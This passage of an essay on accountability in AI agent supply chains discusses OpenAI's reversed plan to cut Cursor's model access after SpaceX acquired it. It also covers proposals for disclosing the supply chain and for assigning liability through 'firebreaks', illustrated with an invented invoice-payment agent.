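Cursor nearly lost a supplier even though it is a large customer with its own contract. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with it. It also refused to supply Cursor with future models, starting with Astra.

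OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice in the contract, which came to 76 days. Developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor were not parties to that contract. According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), they could still connect supported OpenAI models through their own accounts, although those models would disappear from Cursor's managed selection.

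OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. On 12 November, it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 30 November, Cursor took the name Grok Build. Two days later, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. The companies did not publish the financial terms and, according to Clubic, gave almost no detail about the protections.

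For about three months, Cursor's customers could not know which models their tool would offer by the end of the year. They could have learned in advance from a list of subcontractors that they depended on OpenAI, but not about the ownership clause that put their access at risk. A customer that depends heavily on one model should therefore ask who develops it and on what grounds the developer can withdraw it.

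Open weights reduce this risk. Moonshot can change the licence for its next model, but it can't delete copies of Kimi K2.5 that others have already downloaded. A product built on such a model can still lose its host, but a host is usually easier to replace than a model.

### Inspecting the chain

One remedy would be to let users, or investigators acting for them, see the chain. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) made an early case for treating the whole supply chain as the problem. It argues that responsibility for a system is spread among many companies, each of which can see only part of the chain, and it calls the limit of that view the accountability horizon. The accounting-software company, for example, may see its relay but not the relay's supplier.

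Hu and colleagues think that responsibility can't be assigned without a record that extends past such limits. They also give an economic reason for making the record compulsory. Testing how components behave together benefits everyone in a market, but the company that does it pays for it, so each company does best by leaving the testing to others.

With such a record, they would divide responsibility in proportion to each party's causal contribution κ, counting only parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The shares must satisfy

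Σρ(*p*) + ρᵢₙₛₜ = 1

where ρ(*p*) is the share of party *p* and ρᵢₙₛₜ is a remainder for institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed a gap and did not. Suppose the accounting-software company's orchestrator left out the 5,000-euro limit, the payment company's subagent accepted a false match, and each contributed 0.8 to the unapproved payment. With no remainder, each company would bear half of the responsibility. With a remainder of 0.2, each would bear 0.4. The formula doesn't determine how large the remainder should be, so a court or regulator would still have to decide that.

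Companies have reasonable objections to disclosing the chain. Disclosure could expose personal data, reveal trade secrets in prompts and routing rules, and make distillation easier. Publishing a list of security checks would also help people evade them.

Letting only investigators see the chain, and requiring them to keep it confidential, would address some of these objections. The AI Act already does this for technical documentation. But the office manager would then depend on an authority having enough staff and interest to investigate a payment of 6,200 euros.

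The other difficulty is that disclosure creates work, some of it for users. If 10,000 customers each spent two minutes a month inspecting a record, they would spend about 333 hours a month in total. Many would still miss errors, as participants in the Magentic-UI experiment often did.

### Making one party answer for the chain

The other remedy would spare the office manager most of that work. Tomašev and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a person to audit a distant subagent, so they propose liability firebreaks at set points in the chain. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as financial trades.

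In the invoice example, the firebreak could come just before the accounting-software company's agent hands the payment to the payment company. If the accounting-software company accepts liability, the office manager claims the money from it and needn't know that the payment company exists. The accounting-software company can then seek compensation from the payment company under their contract. It is much better placed to do this than she is, because it chose the payment company and can read the contract.

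This matters even more if the fault lies with a relay. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran most of the shadow services that Zhang and colleagues examined. Cobbe, Veale and Singh warn that supply chains cross borders and that companies may exploit differences between countries' rules. The office manager would have little hope of recovering money from an anonymous relay abroad, but she can find the company that sold her employer the software.

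Vendors who object to paying for other companies' mistakes can include that cost in the price. In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 payments a month, one in 5,000 goes wrong, and the average loss is 3,000 euros. The expected loss is 2 × 3,000 = 6,000 euros a month, or 60 cents per payment. If the vendor recovers half from its suppliers, the cost falls to 30 cents. Customers might well accept that for payments, but it would be too much for an agent that only sorts emails.

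Average losses can be a poor guide to a vendor's risk, because one fault in a widely used base model could cause thousands of losses in the same week. Those losses might bankrupt a small vendor, and its promise to cover the chain would be worth very little. A small vendor would need insurance, and an insurer would want to know which models and suppliers the vendor used. Strict liability might also push small vendors out of the market, since large ones could bear the risk more easily.

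Full liability could make customers careless too. If the office manager knew she would get the money back whatever happened, she would have less reason to set a sensible limit or read the agent's questions. A contract could leave her employer responsible for losses caused by its own instructions, but the parties would then need a record of those instructions.

Stopping to ask can instead create the "moral crumple zone" that Tomašev and colleagues warn against, in which a person without real control is included mainly to take the blame. If the agent asked "Continue with payment?" and the office manager clicked yes, the vendor might argue that she had approved everything that followed. The question should at least state the amount, the recipient and any difference from the order, and her approval should cover only those.

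They also expect extra checks to make agents slower and more expensive. Competition could then push vendors to skip the checks, and customers with less money might end up with the least reliable agents. To prevent this, they propose compulsory minimum checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. Such a rule could require a firebreak before every payment, whatever plan the customer had bought.

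Even with liability, the accounting-software company would need records as evidence to recover its loss from the payment company. But liability leaves the job of collecting them to a company that can require them as a condition of doing business. A vendor that had to repay the 6,200 euros would have a strong reason to refuse suppliers whose briefs it couldn't read.
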